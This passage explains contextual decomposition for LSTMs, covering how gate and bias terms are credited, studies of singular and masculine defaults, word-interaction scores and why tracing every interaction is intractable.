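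Jumelet and colleagues consider this a loss of relevant information. They therefore count a term as inside whenever its content comes from the phrase, even if an outside word sets the gate. (The content is whatever the gate multiplies, either the old memory or the new candidate.) They leave the reverse case outside, where the phrase sets the gate and another word supplies the content. Apart from one term made of biases alone, the inside part of the cell state becomes

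$$\beta^c_t = f_t \odot \beta^c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t^{\beta} + i_t^{\beta} \odot g_t^{b}.$$

The phrase's content now passes through the gates at their actual values. In the earlier example of forgetting, a later word shrank a phrase's memory from 0.6 to 0.06. CD counted 0.3 as the phrase's own, whereas this rule counts 0.06.

For "good" in "not good", the input gate's full value of 0.306 now multiplies the candidate of 0.762, so the inside part of the cell state is 0.233 instead of 0.532. The outside part is what remains of "not" in the memory, −0.190. The final tanh gives

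$$\beta_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(0.233) + \tanh(0.043) - \tanh(-0.190)\big) = 0.230.$$

The score of "good" falls from 0.492 to 0.230, which is almost the same as its occlusion score of 0.231. The score of "not" stays at −0.187, because its effect on the gate still counts as outside. An analyst could also take the opposite view and credit the word that closes the gate:

| Who gets the −0.299 | "not" | "good" | Interaction score |
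|---|---|---|---|
| neither word (original CD) | −0.187 | 0.492 | −0.262 |
| "good", which supplies the content (GCD) | −0.187 | 0.230 | 0 |
| "not", which closes the gate | −0.449 | 0.492 | 0 |

All three rows use the same network, which outputs 0.043. In the second and third rows, the word scores add up to that output and leave no interaction to report, though in a larger LSTM the activation functions would still leave some. The second rule is a poor choice for measuring negation, because under it the negation appears only as a low score for "good".

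Jumelet and colleagues took this rule from layer-wise relevance propagation. In 2017, Arras and colleagues proposed that when relevance flows backwards through the product of a gate and its content, the content should receive all of it. They reasoned that the gate already had its effect in the forward pass, when it set how much of the content got through.

*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, a later chapter by Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), adds a mathematical argument for giving all the relevance to the content. A sigmoid gate never reaches zero, so the product of gate and content can be zero only where the content is zero. Expanding the product around the nearest such point leaves no first-order term for the gate. The chapter also compares this rule with three others, which divide the relevance equally, in proportion to the two inputs, or by their absolute sizes. On movie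 reviews, these three were hardly better than chance at identifying the words that mattered to the classifier, while the rule favoring the content matched the best methods in the comparison.

But in an example from the same chapter, this rule misses an important input. An agent moves along a line and collects coins, which earn a reward only after it has picked up a moneybag. The LSTM that predicted the reward stored the moneybag in memory and used it to open the input gate of a coin counter. The rule assigned the moneybag no relevance, although no coin would have counted without it. Sending part of the relevance through the gate fixed this. "Not" is similar to the moneybag, since most of its effect in "not good" goes through a gate.

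### What to do with the biases

The product of two bias shares, $i_t^b \odot g_t^b$, enters the memory at every step. Murdoch and colleagues always exclude it from the phrase's share, but Jumelet and colleagues include it whenever the current word belongs to the phrase. They credit this change to *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018). With this change, each step's bias term goes to the word at that step, so none is left over when every word has a score. As a side effect, a five-word phrase gets five of these terms and a single word gets one, whatever the words mean.

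This completes the set that Jumelet and colleagues label IN. They also define two sets for studying the biases themselves.

The bias-only set has no word in focus. Its inside part starts with the network's initial states and accumulates what the biases add. Words add no content to it, but they can still open or close the gates that act on it, because Jumelet and colleagues wanted to account for how a sentence gates the biases. The result indicates what the network favours by default.

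The no-bias set keeps a phrase in focus but counts every term with a bias share as outside the focus. If the phrase's score still favours the right answer, the phrase's support for that answer doesn't depend on the biases.

| Gate share × content share | Number of terms | Original CD | IN | Bias-only | No-bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phrase × phrase | 2 | inside | inside | inside | inside |
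| phrase × bias, or bias × phrase | 3 | inside | inside | inside | outside |
| outside × phrase | 2 | outside | inside | inside | inside |
| bias × bias | 1 | outside | inside during the phrase | inside | outside |
| phrase × outside | 2 | outside | outside | outside | outside |
| all others | 5 | outside | outside | outside | outside |

(In the bias-only column, "phrase" stands for whatever has grown out of the biases and the initial states.)

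### Singular as the default

Jumelet and colleagues applied these sets to an English language model that Gulordava and colleagues released in 2018, an LSTM with two layers of 650 units each, trained on Wikipedia text. The test sentences, from Lakretz and colleagues, follow fixed templates. Some are simple, like "The athletes approve". Others have a noun or a name between the subject and the verb, as in "The boys near the car greet" or "The women near John remember". A noun in that position is called an attractor because it can cause the verb to agree with it instead of the subject.

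The test stops just before the verb and compares the logits of its singular and plural forms. The network is correct if the form that matches the subject has the higher logit, so guessing would be right half the time. For each split, Jumelet and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the inside scores and the output layer's bias, a fixed number for each word in the vocabulary. The subject-only column below gives the results for the IN set with the subject in focus. All figures are percentages correct, with the activation functions averaged over all orders of their inputs.

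| Sentences | Full model | Subject-only | Bias-only | No-bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, singular | 100 | 73.3 | 97.3 | 69.7 |
| Simple, plural | 100 | 100 | 32.7 | 100 |
| Singular subject, singular noun between | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 72.7 |
| Singular subject, plural noun between | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 |
| Plural subject, singular noun between | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Plural subject, plural noun between | 99.0 | 100 | 7.0 | 99.8 |
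| Singular subject, name between | 99.3 | 97.7 | 99.4 | 76.2 |
| Plural subject, name between | 68.9 | 98.3 | 1.3 | 99.9 |

The bias-only split nearly always favors the singular verb, so it is almost always right on singular sentences and usually wrong on plural ones. A plural subject's score, taken alone, almost always favors the plural verb. This is clearest when a name comes between subject and verb. The full model gets only 68.9% of these plural sentences right, but the subject's score alone favors the right verb in 98.3%. The network encodes that the subject is plural, but something else in the sentence or the biases outweighs it.

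Jumelet and colleagues conclude that singular is the network's default and that a plural verb requires explicit evidence. They also measured each word's share of the verb's logit and found a similar pattern. For plural verbs, most of the logit came from the plural subject, while for singular verbs, a good deal also came from words that have no grammatical number. Jumelet and colleagues report similar results for a second language model, by Józefowicz and colleagues.

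The output layer's bias is higher on average for plural verbs, so it works against the singular default. Without it, the subject-only split rises from 73.3% to 91.3% on simple singular sentences, and the no-bias split from 69.7% to 86.3%. The singular default must therefore come from the biases inside the LSTM or from its initial states, and the bias-only set doesn't separate these two.

The LSTM defaults to the singular, even though the plural forms of the test verbs were over five times as common in the training text. Jumelet and colleagues find this surprising. It may be less surprising if they counted word forms, because an English plural verb looks like an infinitive. A count of "approve", for example, would include "to approve" and "will approve", where it isn't plural.

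All of these splits use the gate values from the original run, with the whole sentence and all the biases present. They differ only in which interactions they assign to the phrase. The 69.7% accuracy in the no-bias column therefore doesn't measure how well the network would do if its biases were deleted.

*Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) gives some support for this account by applying layer-wise relevance propagation to the same network. Across sentence templates, the network's accuracy had a correlation of 0.65 with the percentage of sentences in which the subject had the largest score. But "the" often scored as high as the nouns, although it goes with both singular and plural nouns. In sentences such as "The senator knows many different foreign languages and is", a singular subject counted slightly against the correct verb, and "the" made up for it.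 This fits the finding that words without number support singular verbs. However, Hao's method also gives gates no credit, so both studies could contain the same error from that assumption.

Some transformers also have difficulty with plural subjects before a name. Jumelet (2020), in *diagNNose*, ran the same sentences through three transformers, and all three were less accurate with plural subjects than with singular ones. BERT's accuracy fell from 93.0% to 88.4%, RoBERTa's from 75.7% to 65.9%, and DistilRoBERTa's from 81.5% to 32.4%. These figures measure whole models, so they are compatible with either a singular default or the name acting as an attractor.

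### Masculine as the default

The second experiment concerns pronouns. After "The father likes the woman, because", both "he" and "she" are reasonable continuations, so accuracy can't show whether the network connects the pronoun to the right person. A decomposition can at least show which noun contributed to the prediction of each pronoun.

Jumelet and colleagues built their sentences from the templates of WinoBias, a dataset for testing gender bias. One version used nouns with a definite gender, such as "king" and "bride". The other used gender-neutral job titles that are stereotypically male or female, such as "doctor" and "nurse". Each version had 500 sentences for each of the four combinations of subject and object gender. The table gives the percentage of sentences in which "he" scored higher than "she".

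| Subject, object | Gendered nouns: full model | Gendered nouns: subject-only | Job titles: full model | Job titles: subject-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| male, male | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| male, female | 58.6 | 100 | 94.6 | 100 |
| female, male | 37.0 | 29.2 | 88.8 | 90.6 |
| female, female | 1.2 | 77.2 | 84.6 | 92.8 |

The bias-only split gave "he" in every sentence of both versions. The network can override this default, since it almost always predicted "she" when both people were unambiguously female.

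The 77.2% in the bottom row is far above the full model's 1.2% because of the output layer's bias, which is 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she". That difference alone multiplies the odds of "he" by about five, and the score of a single female noun is often too small to overcome it. Without the bias, the figure drops to 0.8%, which means that the female subject scored higher for "she" than for "he" in nearly every sentence. Both figures describe the same 500 sentences, and reporting only the 77.2% would badly misrepresent what the noun contributes.

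With job titles, the network chose "he" in at least 84.6% of sentences for every combination. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that it treats stereotypically male jobs as male but does not treat stereotypically female jobs as female. The second claim is a little too strong, because without the output bias, stereotypically female subjects favoured "he" in about 76% of sentences, compared with nearly 100% for stereotypically male ones. The female stereotype therefore has an effect, but one usually too small to overcome the default. Frequency is a more plausible explanation here than it was for verbs, since "he" was nearly four times as common as "she" in the training text.

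In *Do LSTMs See Gender?*, Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2022) retrained an LSTM of the same design on French and tested whether adjectives agreed in gender with their nouns. When a noun of the other gender but the same number came between them, accuracy was 91% for singular nouns and 86% for plural ones. The singular articles "le" and "la" show gender, while the plural "les" doesn't, so they suspect that the network relies partly on the article. Accuracy alone can't confirm this, but a decomposition of this kind could provide more direct evidence by scoring the article and the noun separately.

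### How much the position of the bias matters

Jumelet and colleagues published their results both with all orders averaged, as they prefer, and with the bias first, as in the original CD. Some of the numbers differ enormously. Again, these are percentages correct on verbs:

| Sentences | Order | Subject-only | Bias-only | No-bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, singular | all orders | 73.3 | 97.3 | 69.7 |
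| Simple, singular | bias first | 100 | 100 | 7.7 |
| Simple, plural | all orders | 100 | 32.7 | 100 |
| Simple, plural | bias first | 100 | 7.3 | 65.7 |
| Singular subject, plural noun between | all orders | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 |
| Singular subject, plural noun between | bias first | 91.7 | 100 | 14.3 |
| Plural subject, singular noun between | all orders | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Plural subject, singular noun between | bias first | 100 | 0 | 82.7 |

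For the same network and the same simple singular sentences, the no-bias split is right 69.7% of the time under one convention and 7.7% under the other. When the bias goes first, it gets a larger share of each activation, and the no-bias set then excludes everything connected with that share from the phrase's contribution.

In the toy network, this can even reverse a score's sign. When the bias enters first, its share of the input gate in "not good" is 0.5, and the remaining shares add up to −0.194. The no-bias set multiplies the candidate from "good" by that negative number, so "good" scores −0.146. If the sigmoid's resting 0.5 instead goes to whichever input enters first, averaged over all orders, the bias gets only a third of it and "good" scores +0.106.

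Under both conventions, the bias-only split favours singular verbs and "he", and a plural subject is enough to produce a plural verb. Assigning the bias terms outside the phrase also hurts singular sentences more than plural ones, with 69.7% against 100% under one convention and 7.7% against 65.7% under the other. This is fairly good evidence for a default, at least in this network.

Claims about the size of the effect are much less secure. The subject alone gives the right verb in only 73.3% of simple singular sentences when all orders are averaged, but in all of them when the bias comes first. Only the first result suggests that the network needs something besides the subject. Jumelet and colleagues also write that the network without bias interactions has "a strong preference towards plural verbs". That describes the bias-first results well, but under their preferred convention the no-bias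 split still picks the singular verb in most singular sentences.

The pronoun results follow the same pattern. When a female subject appears with a male object, the subject-only split favours "he" in 29.2% of sentences with all orders and 6.2% with the bias first. The bias-only split favours "he" in every sentence in both cases.

It is best to choose the rule before looking at any CD scores. The original rule suits questions about what a phrase expresses apart from its context, while the IN set is better for tracing which word supplied information that reached the output. Neither credits a word for its effect on other words' content, so a study of negation needs the interaction score or a rule that credits the gate.

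It also helps to list the biases' contribution separately from the words', as Jumelet's diagNNose library does, so that a reader can see when a prediction depends more on the biases than on the sentence. Averaging over all orders and putting the bias first are both defensible, and running both takes little compute. If a conclusion depends on which one the analyst used, as the gap between 7.7% and 69.7% does, it reflects the convention as much as the network.

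## Measuring the interaction between two words or phrases

CD's original rule keeps cross-terms between the phrase and other words out of the phrase's score. To find out how two words combine, a user therefore runs the algorithm three times, with $A$ in focus, then $B$, then both, and subtracts:

$$I(A,B) = s(A \cup B) - s(A) - s(B)$$

Here $s$ is the CD score. If it is the score for the positive class, a negative interaction means the combination is less positive than expected from its parts.

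### Where the −0.262 comes from

For "not good" in the toy LSTM, the subtraction gives 0.043 − 0.492 + 0.187 = −0.262.

The final cell state is the sum of three pieces. The remaining memory of "not" contributes −0.190, "good" contributes 0.532, and the cross-term, in which "not" closes the input gate on "good", contributes −0.299. All three are inside when both words are in focus, but the cross-term is outside when only one word is. Subtracting the two single-word contributions from the joint contribution in the cell state therefore gives exactly the cross-term, 0.043 − 0.532 + 0.190 = −0.299.

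The final tanh shrinks this to −0.262. The cross-term enters the tanh together with "not" in one run and with "good" in another. If the three pieces instead entered separately and we averaged over all orders, the cross-term's share would be −0.279.

We can check the arithmetic using the outside part of "good", which was −0.449. This equals the score of "not" (−0.187) plus the interaction (−0.262). The two must be equal in a two-word sentence with no bias terms left over, so the match doesn't show that the split is a good one. In a longer sentence, the outside part would also include the effects of the other words.

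Occlusion scores give this interaction the wrong sign. Blanking "not" changes the output by −0.463, blanking "good" by 0.231, and blanking both by 0.043. Subtracting the two single-word scores from the score for both gives +0.275. Each word's occlusion score already includes the whole interaction, so the subtraction removes it twice. Scoring each word by feeding it in alone instead gives −0.275, close to CD's answer.

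### Negation in film reviews

Murdoch and colleagues used interaction scores to test whether a trained LSTM had learned negation. Their network had 168 hidden units and classified film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank with 87.2% accuracy. The treebank divides each review into phrases, each made of two smaller ones, and includes a human sentiment label for every phrase.

They searched the training set for phrases of fewer than ten words in which the first part had a negation word among its first two words and the second part was positive or negative. Their list had eleven negation words, including "not", "never", "lacks" and "remotely". Because the labels were noisy, they also accepted phrases whose second part contained a non-neutral phrase, as long as the whole phrase had a non-neutral label. They classed each negation as positive or negative by the label of the whole phrase,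 so "isn't a bad film" counted as positive and "isn't very interesting" as negative.

They measured the interaction in each negated phrase by subtracting the scores of the negation term and the phrase it negates from the score of the whole. The interaction scores for positive and negative negations were clearly separated, and both lay towards the outer edges of the distribution of all interactions in phrases of fewer than five words. Occlusion, the only other method they compared that could produce interactions, picked up some negations, but its scores for the two kinds overlapped around zero, so it missed many.

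Comparison with ordinary interactions is important because a nonlinear network can have interactions that its training data did not require. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, trained small non-recurrent networks on an artificial language in which the effects of a word and its grammatical class simply added up. In networks with a nonlinear activation function, they still detected an interaction between word and class in 45% of runs, against 5% expected by chance. The interaction was tiny, with a median of 0.56% of the representation in the widest networks. An interaction above zero is therefore weak evidence of a learned rule, while one far outside the usual range is much better evidence.

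Murdoch and colleagues plot the separation as distributions but don't report the number of phrases or an error rate. The phrases also come from the LSTM's training data, so the experiment doesn't show that the same mechanism works on negations the LSTM wasn't trained on.

### Vectors for phrases and interactions

CD computes a phrase's score from the inside part $\beta_T$, which is a vector. Applying the same subtraction to these vectors gives a vector for an interaction. Murdoch and colleagues averaged the vectors for each word and each two-part interaction over the training and validation sets. They then found the nearest neighbours of a few of these averages by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors.

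| Word or interaction | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|
| not entertaining | not funny, not engaging, never satisfactory, not well, not fit |
| not bad | never dull, n't drag, never fails, without sham, without missing |
| very funny | well-put-together piece, entertaining romp, very good, surprisingly sweet, very well-written |
| entertaining | intelligent, engaging, satisfying, admirable, funny |
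| bad | dull, drag, awful, tired, dreary |

The vector for "not bad" is closer to those for other negations of something bad than to those for plain praise such as "admirable". This might mean that the vectors preserve how a phrase came to be positive. However, every interaction in the table has only interactions as neighbours, and every word has only words. This would also happen if the search covered the two groups separately, and Murdoch and colleagues don't specify whether it did. They call this evidence anecdotal.

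How current language models process negation is still an open question, and an interaction score alone can't settle it. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, compare two mechanisms in transformers. A model could suppress the answers that fit the negated concept, or construct a representation of the negated phrase, so that "not gas" promotes "solid" and "liquid". They found both in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with construction more prominent. In contrast, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that models suppress the original answer while promoting a favoured alternative of the same type. This often fails. When asked a negated version of a question it had answered correctly, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer in 52% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 40%.

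Suppression and construction would both give "not good" a negative interaction. The toy LSTM uses suppression, because "not" closes a gate. In a trained network, telling the two apart requires examining the vectors or the gates.

### Interaction and sentence structure

Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, turned the subtraction into a measure that they could average over many word pairs. Their Decompositional Interdependence (DI) is

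$$DI^t(A,B) = \frac{\lVert h^t_{A \cup B} - (h^t_A + h^t_B)\rVert_2}{\lVert h^t_{A \cup B}\rVert_2},$$

where $h^t_A$ is the inside part of the hidden state at step $t$ with $A$ in focus, and the double bars give the length of a vector. DI is zero if the two contributions simply add up. The words don't have to be adjacent, because CD's equations only ask at each step whether the current word is in focus.

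Dividing by the length of the combined vector makes pairs comparable, but it also makes DI large when the two words nearly cancel and leave a small denominator. This is the main reason DI is so high for "not good", at 0.262/0.043, or about 6.1. DI also drops the sign, so it can't distinguish negation from emphasis.

Saphra and Lopez trained a one-layer LSTM language model with 400 units on Wikipedia text and measured DI on English sentences with known grammatical structure. They measured the syntactic distance between two words by counting the links on the path connecting them, where each link joins a word to the word it depends on. In "Socrates asked the student trick questions", "trick" is one link from "questions", two from "asked" and four from "the".

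Words close together in a sentence had higher DI, and such words tend to be grammatically related. Saphra and Lopez therefore compared only pairs with the same number of words between them. Within these groups, DI still broadly fell as syntactic distance grew, most clearly for words further apart. The trend held for word classes that readily accept new members, such as nouns, and for those that rarely do, such as prepositions. An earlier version of the study, *Word Interdependence Exposes How LSTMs Compose Representations* (Saphra and Lopez, 2020), found the same trend using logits instead of hidden states.

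The pattern doesn't seem to depend on CD or on LSTMs. Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (*Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, 2024) measured interactions in the transformers GPT-2 and BERT by replacing words with padding. With word distance held fixed, every statistically significant correlation between interaction and syntactic distance was negative, and the correlations were stronger in BERT. Interactions were also often stronger within set expressions such as "break a leg", whose meaning doesn't follow from the separate words.

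The two-term formula in Murdoch and colleagues' paper is the one to use when reproducing DI, because Murdoch's dissertation and Saphra and Lopez's appendix both print it with the same mistake. Using the misprinted version for the final tanh in "not good" would shrink the interaction from −0.262 to −0.021.

### How an LSTM learns "either … or"

Saphra and Lopez also used DI to study training. In "Either Socrates is mortal or not", a language model has to carry information from "either" across the words in between to predict "or". They asked whether an LSTM learns this link independently or builds it on a span it has already learned.

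They generated a corpus of a million random tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000 symbols and inserted 1,000 examples of a rule in which an opening symbol, a span of fixed length and a closing symbol follow one another. There were 100 different spans, and each appeared ten times inside the rule. In the "familiar" version of the corpus, each span also appeared 1,000 times elsewhere, so the network could memorise it separately. (With spans of eight symbols, those repeats would take up 800,000 tokens, so the familiar corpus was probably much more predictable overall.)

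A 200-unit LSTM trained on familiar spans learned to predict the closing symbol sooner when the test used the same spans. According to the earlier version of the study, its best performance was lower than that of the LSTM trained on unfamiliar spans, and it got worse with further training. On new random spans, it never learned to predict the closing symbol.

CD suggests that the LSTM trained on familiar spans had learned the rule anyway. With only the opening symbol in focus, the inside part predicted the closing symbol at the right step, even on new spans, and did so earlier in training than in the LSTM trained on unfamiliar spans. Saphra and Lopez then added the span's symbols to the focus one at a time. In the LSTM trained on unfamiliar spans, the opening symbol alone gave the closing symbol a high probability. In the one trained on familiar spans, each added symbol raised the probability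 substantially. DI between the opening symbol and the span was also much higher in this LSTM and grew throughout training.

Saphra and Lopez conclude that LSTMs learn from the bottom up, using short sequences they already know to learn longer rules. The faster learning alone is weak evidence for this, because they also found that familiar spans produce smaller error gradients, which could explain the speedup instead. The high DI is more direct evidence that the network came to rely on the combination. But it doesn't show that the network learned the span first, since a network could also learn the link first and tie it to particular spans later.

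### What the subtraction leaves out

An interaction score is a single number taken at the end of a sentence or, for DI, at the later of the two words. In "not a very good film", "not" could affect the gates at "very", "good" or "film", and a user can't tell from the final score which it affected. Saving the cross-terms at every step shows this, as well as which word set the gate and which supplied the content. These terms don't add up to the final score, because later gates and activation functions change them.

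The subtraction also treats the two words symmetrically. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) measures directional interactions by recording how one token's score changes when another is removed. In an example from the language model Gemma 3, "pulmonary" mattered more when "embolism" was present, but "embolism" mattered less when "pulmonary" was present. Applying this method to CD scores would reveal little of the interaction, because they already exclude most of it. For example, blanking "not" only changes the score of "good" from 0.492 to 0.506.

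With three words, there is the further problem of effects that need all of them. Subtracting the scores of "not" and "very good" from that of "not very good" gives a mixture of two pair effects and a three-word effect. Scoring every combination can isolate the three-word effect:

$$s(abc) - s(ab) - s(ac) - s(bc) + s(a) + s(b) + s(c)$$

If a user wants to report only words and pairs, a rule has to divide this remainder. The Shapley interaction index, as *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) defines it for $n$ words, averages the four-term difference $\Delta_{ij}$ from the first section over all sets $S$ of other words:

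$$\phi_{ij} = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(S)$$

With three words, this gives equal weight to the pair's interaction with and without the third word. *InstaSHAP* (2025) compares this index with two later ones, the Shapley–Taylor index and the n-Shapley values. Suppose the output is 1 if all three words are present and 0 otherwise:

| Rule | Each pair | Each word | Total |
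|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/2 | not defined | 3/2 from pairs |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| n-Shapley values | 1/2 | −1/6 | 1 |

Every rule gives each pair a positive score here, even though no pair has any effect on its own. Averaging can also hide variation between contexts. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a pair's interaction varies most when an intermediate share of the other inputs is present.

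### The model or the linearisation

The score also depends on how CD divides activation functions. For "not good", the interaction is −0.275 if the phrase always enters before outside inputs and −0.248 if it always enters after them, so the published average of −0.262 is fairly stable. But under Jumelet and colleagues' rule, which credits the word that supplies the content, there is no interaction.

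CD can also miss interactions that don't involve gates. Take an LSTM with all gates fixed at 1, in which each word adds 0.8 to the memory. Two words together produce an output of tanh(1.6) = 0.922, and each alone produces 0.664, so feeding them in separately gives an interaction of 0.922 − 2 × 0.664 = −0.406. CD gives zero, because its averaging assigns half of the 0.922 to each word. If a third such word follows, CD gives the first two an interaction of −0.105, although the way they combine hasn't changed. Saphra and Lopez acknowledge that DI depends on how CD divides credit between a phrase and its interactions, even though their inside and outside parts added up to the logits with an error below 0.00001.

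Splitting the predictions of newer recurrent language models involves a similar choice. Mamba, the best-known of these models, updates its memory step by step but computes its gates from the current input and a few neighbouring tokens instead of from the previous hidden state. In *LaTIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) split Mamba's output into contributions from individual tokens. Because the model applies an activation function to several tokens at once, they treated the function as if it were additive and measured the resulting error. In a 48-layer model, this error averaged 0.21 per layer in the first third and 0.57 in the last. When they removed the activation and continued training, the error fell to zero and translation quality barely changed (83.3 against 83.4 on a standard measure). CD avoids such an error by including the discrepancy in the contributions, which makes it harder to see.

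LaTIM calls these contributions token-to-token interactions, but they measure how much one token adds to another's output, not how far the combined effect of two tokens differs from the sum of their separate effects. Mamba's weights on earlier tokens are also harder to interpret than attention weights. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) points out that they are full matrices and are not guaranteed to be positive.

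Pair scores may also miss much of what such a model computes. Cohen-Karlik, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *On the Expressivity of Selective State-Space Layers*, write the last output of a simplified Mamba layer, for a sequence of single numbers, as

$$y_L = \sum_{j=1}^{L} c_j \Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{L-1} x_k\Big)\, x_L^2\, x_j^2.$$

The term for $j = 1$ multiplies all the tokens in the sequence together. In the corresponding formula for a layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the attention in transformers, each term involves at most two tokens, $x_j$ and $x_L$. Pair scores could therefore in principle account for all the interactions in the linear attention layer, but not for those in the Mamba layer.

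## Why tracing every interaction is intractable

Each run of CD separates one chosen phrase from everything else. A more ambitious method would keep every cross-term separate. It would start at the first word, multiply out the gates at every step, and record which word set each gate and which word supplied the content. Anyone could then look up any interaction without first guessing which phrases matter.

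The trouble is the length of the list. Murdoch and colleagues don't count the terms, but we can derive the number from their equations.

### Counting the terms

Suppose the cell state after some word is a sum of $N$ terms. If the output gate is not decomposed, as in CD, the hidden state also has $N$ terms, because the final tanh is split into one share per term. At the next word, every gate then has $N + 2$ inputs: the $N$ terms of the hidden state, the new word and the bias. Linearising the gate turns it into a sum of $N + 2$ shares.

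The forget gate multiplies the $N$ old terms, which gives $N(N+2)$ products. The input gate multiplies the candidate, which also has $N + 2$ shares, and this gives $(N+2)^2$ more. The new cell state therefore has

$$N(N+2) + (N+2)^2 = 2(N+1)(N+2)$$

terms. The memory starts out empty, so $N = 0$ before the first word.

| Words read | Terms in the cell state |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 60 |
| 3 | 7,564 |
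| 4 | 114,473,580 |
| 5 | about 2.6 × 10¹⁶ |

Each new word roughly squares the count and then doubles it. After ten words, the number of terms has 535 digits.

Every term is a vector with one entry per hidden unit. In Murdoch and colleagues' film-review network, which has 168 units, the terms would fill about 77 gigabytes after four words and about 18 million terabytes after five, at four bytes per number. Splitting the output gate as well, as Jumelet and colleagues do, makes the number of terms grow even faster, to 140 after two words and 2,161,884 after three.

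CD multiplies out the same gates but starts each step with at most two parts, an inside part and an outside part. It adds the step's 15 cross-terms back into these two parts, so the number of terms doesn't grow from step to step. After this sum, CD can't separate the contributions of individual outside words.

Many of the possible terms can be zero in a small network. In the one-unit LSTM that reads "not good", only four of the 60 are nonzero:

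| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| what "not" wrote to memory, halved by the forget gate | −0.190 |
| "good" opening the input gate on its own content | 0.151 |
| the input gate's resting 0.5 times the content of "good" | 0.381 |
| "not" closing the input gate on the content of "good" | −0.299 |

They add up to the cell state of 0.043. This list is short because most of the toy network's weights are zero. Training rarely leaves a weight at exactly zero, so a trained network would have few exact zeros in its list.

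### Merging terms that involve the same words

The two middle terms in the table both involve just "good" and differ only in the path of its effect. Adding them shortens the list to −0.190 for "not", 0.532 for "good" and −0.299 for the pair. The shorter list is better for most purposes, since few people who ask about a word want to know how much of its effect came through the gate's resting value.

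Merging all terms that involve the same words leaves at most one entry per set of words, plus one for the terms that come from biases alone. A sentence of $T$ words has $2^T - 1$ non-empty sets of words, because each word is either in a set or not. That is 1,023 sets for 10 words, 1,048,575 for 20 and about 1.1 trillion for 40.

An LSTM can produce an entry for each of these sets. The first word in the set supplies content, the set's other words act on it through the forget gate, and the gate's bias share carries it past the words in between.

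Merging slows the growth a great deal, because each new word doubles the list instead of squaring it. With 168 numbers per set, a 25-word sentence needs about 23 gigabytes, which is feasible, but a 40-word sentence needs about 740 terabytes.

### Dividing an activation among many terms

These counts assume that each gate has already been written as a sum of shares, but computing the shares is harder than storing the terms. CD averages over all $N!$ orders of an activation function's $N$ inputs. In each order, an input's share depends only on which inputs come before it, regardless of their order, so the function has to be evaluated at $2^N$ partial sums, one for each possible group of inputs.

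With CD's four inputs, that is at most 16. With 20 inputs there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders or 1,048,576 partial sums.

In the unmerged trace, the tanh at the end of the second word already has 60 inputs. Dividing its output exactly among them by this method takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ partial sums for each entry of the vector. The method therefore becomes intractable at the second word, when the list of terms is still very short.

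Merging before each activation function delays the problem by only a few words. After five words there are 31 word sets and one group of bias terms, so the tanh has 32 inputs and needs 4.3 billion partial sums per entry. After six words it has 64 inputs and needs 1.8 × 10¹⁹ partial sums per entry.

A telescoping sum in one fixed order would need only $N$ evaluations, but word sets have no natural order. Nothing in the network determines whether the joint effect of "not" and "good" should come before or after the effect of "very".

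### What CD costs instead

CD makes one pass through the sentence for each phrase in focus, and each pass has $T$ steps, so scoring all $T$ words separately takes $T^2$ steps. Arras and colleagues say this takes a lot of computation and put CD in the same class as occlusion. Gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation need only two passes for all the words together. For a 40-word sentence, CD takes 1,600 steps, while either of those methods takes 80.

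There are $T(T+1)/2$ unbroken runs of words in a sentence, so scoring all of them takes that many passes:

| Words in the sentence | Passes for single words | Passes for all unbroken phrases | Passes for all word sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 20 | 210 | 1,048,575 |
| 40 | 40 | 820 | 1.1 trillion |
| 160 | 160 | 12,880 | 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ |

The last column applies if the user puts every possible set of words in focus, including sets with gaps.

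For 40 words, 820 passes take 32,800 steps. A program can cut this to 11,480 without changing any score. The inside part is zero until the phrase begins, so the steps before the phrase can come from one ordinary run of the LSTM. Phrases that begin at the same word also share their calculations until one of them ends.

Scoring the interaction of every pair of single words in a 40-word sentence takes 820 passes, 40 for the words and 780 for the pairs. Adding every set of three words takes another 9,880.

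Even this modest amount of computation mattered in 2018. Murdoch and colleagues also trained an LSTM on Yelp reviews, which average 160.1 words, but reported explanations only for a random subset of reviews with at most 40 words, "for computational reasons". They were running five methods and don't say which was the bottleneck.

CD merges terms before they enter an activation function, which changes their shares, so its totals can differ from the sums of the entries in a full trace. In the earlier example, merging changed a phrase's total from 1.34 to 1.24. A related problem is that changing the words outside the focus can alter the phrase's own part, which is why Saphra and Lopez call CD "only an approximation".

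### Interactions defined by masking words

Another way to define interactions ignores the inside of the network and looks only at its output when some words are blank. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *HarsanyiNet*, use a definition that goes back to work by Harsanyi in 1963. Let $V(S)$ be the output with only the words in $S$ present, minus the output with every word blank. The interaction of the set $S$ is whatever its smaller subsets don't already explain:

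$$I(S) = V(S) - \sum_{L \subsetneq S} I(L), \qquad I(\varnothing) = 0$$

For a single word, this is the effect of that word alone. For the pair "not good" in the toy LSTM, it is the −0.275 that came from feeding in each word alone.

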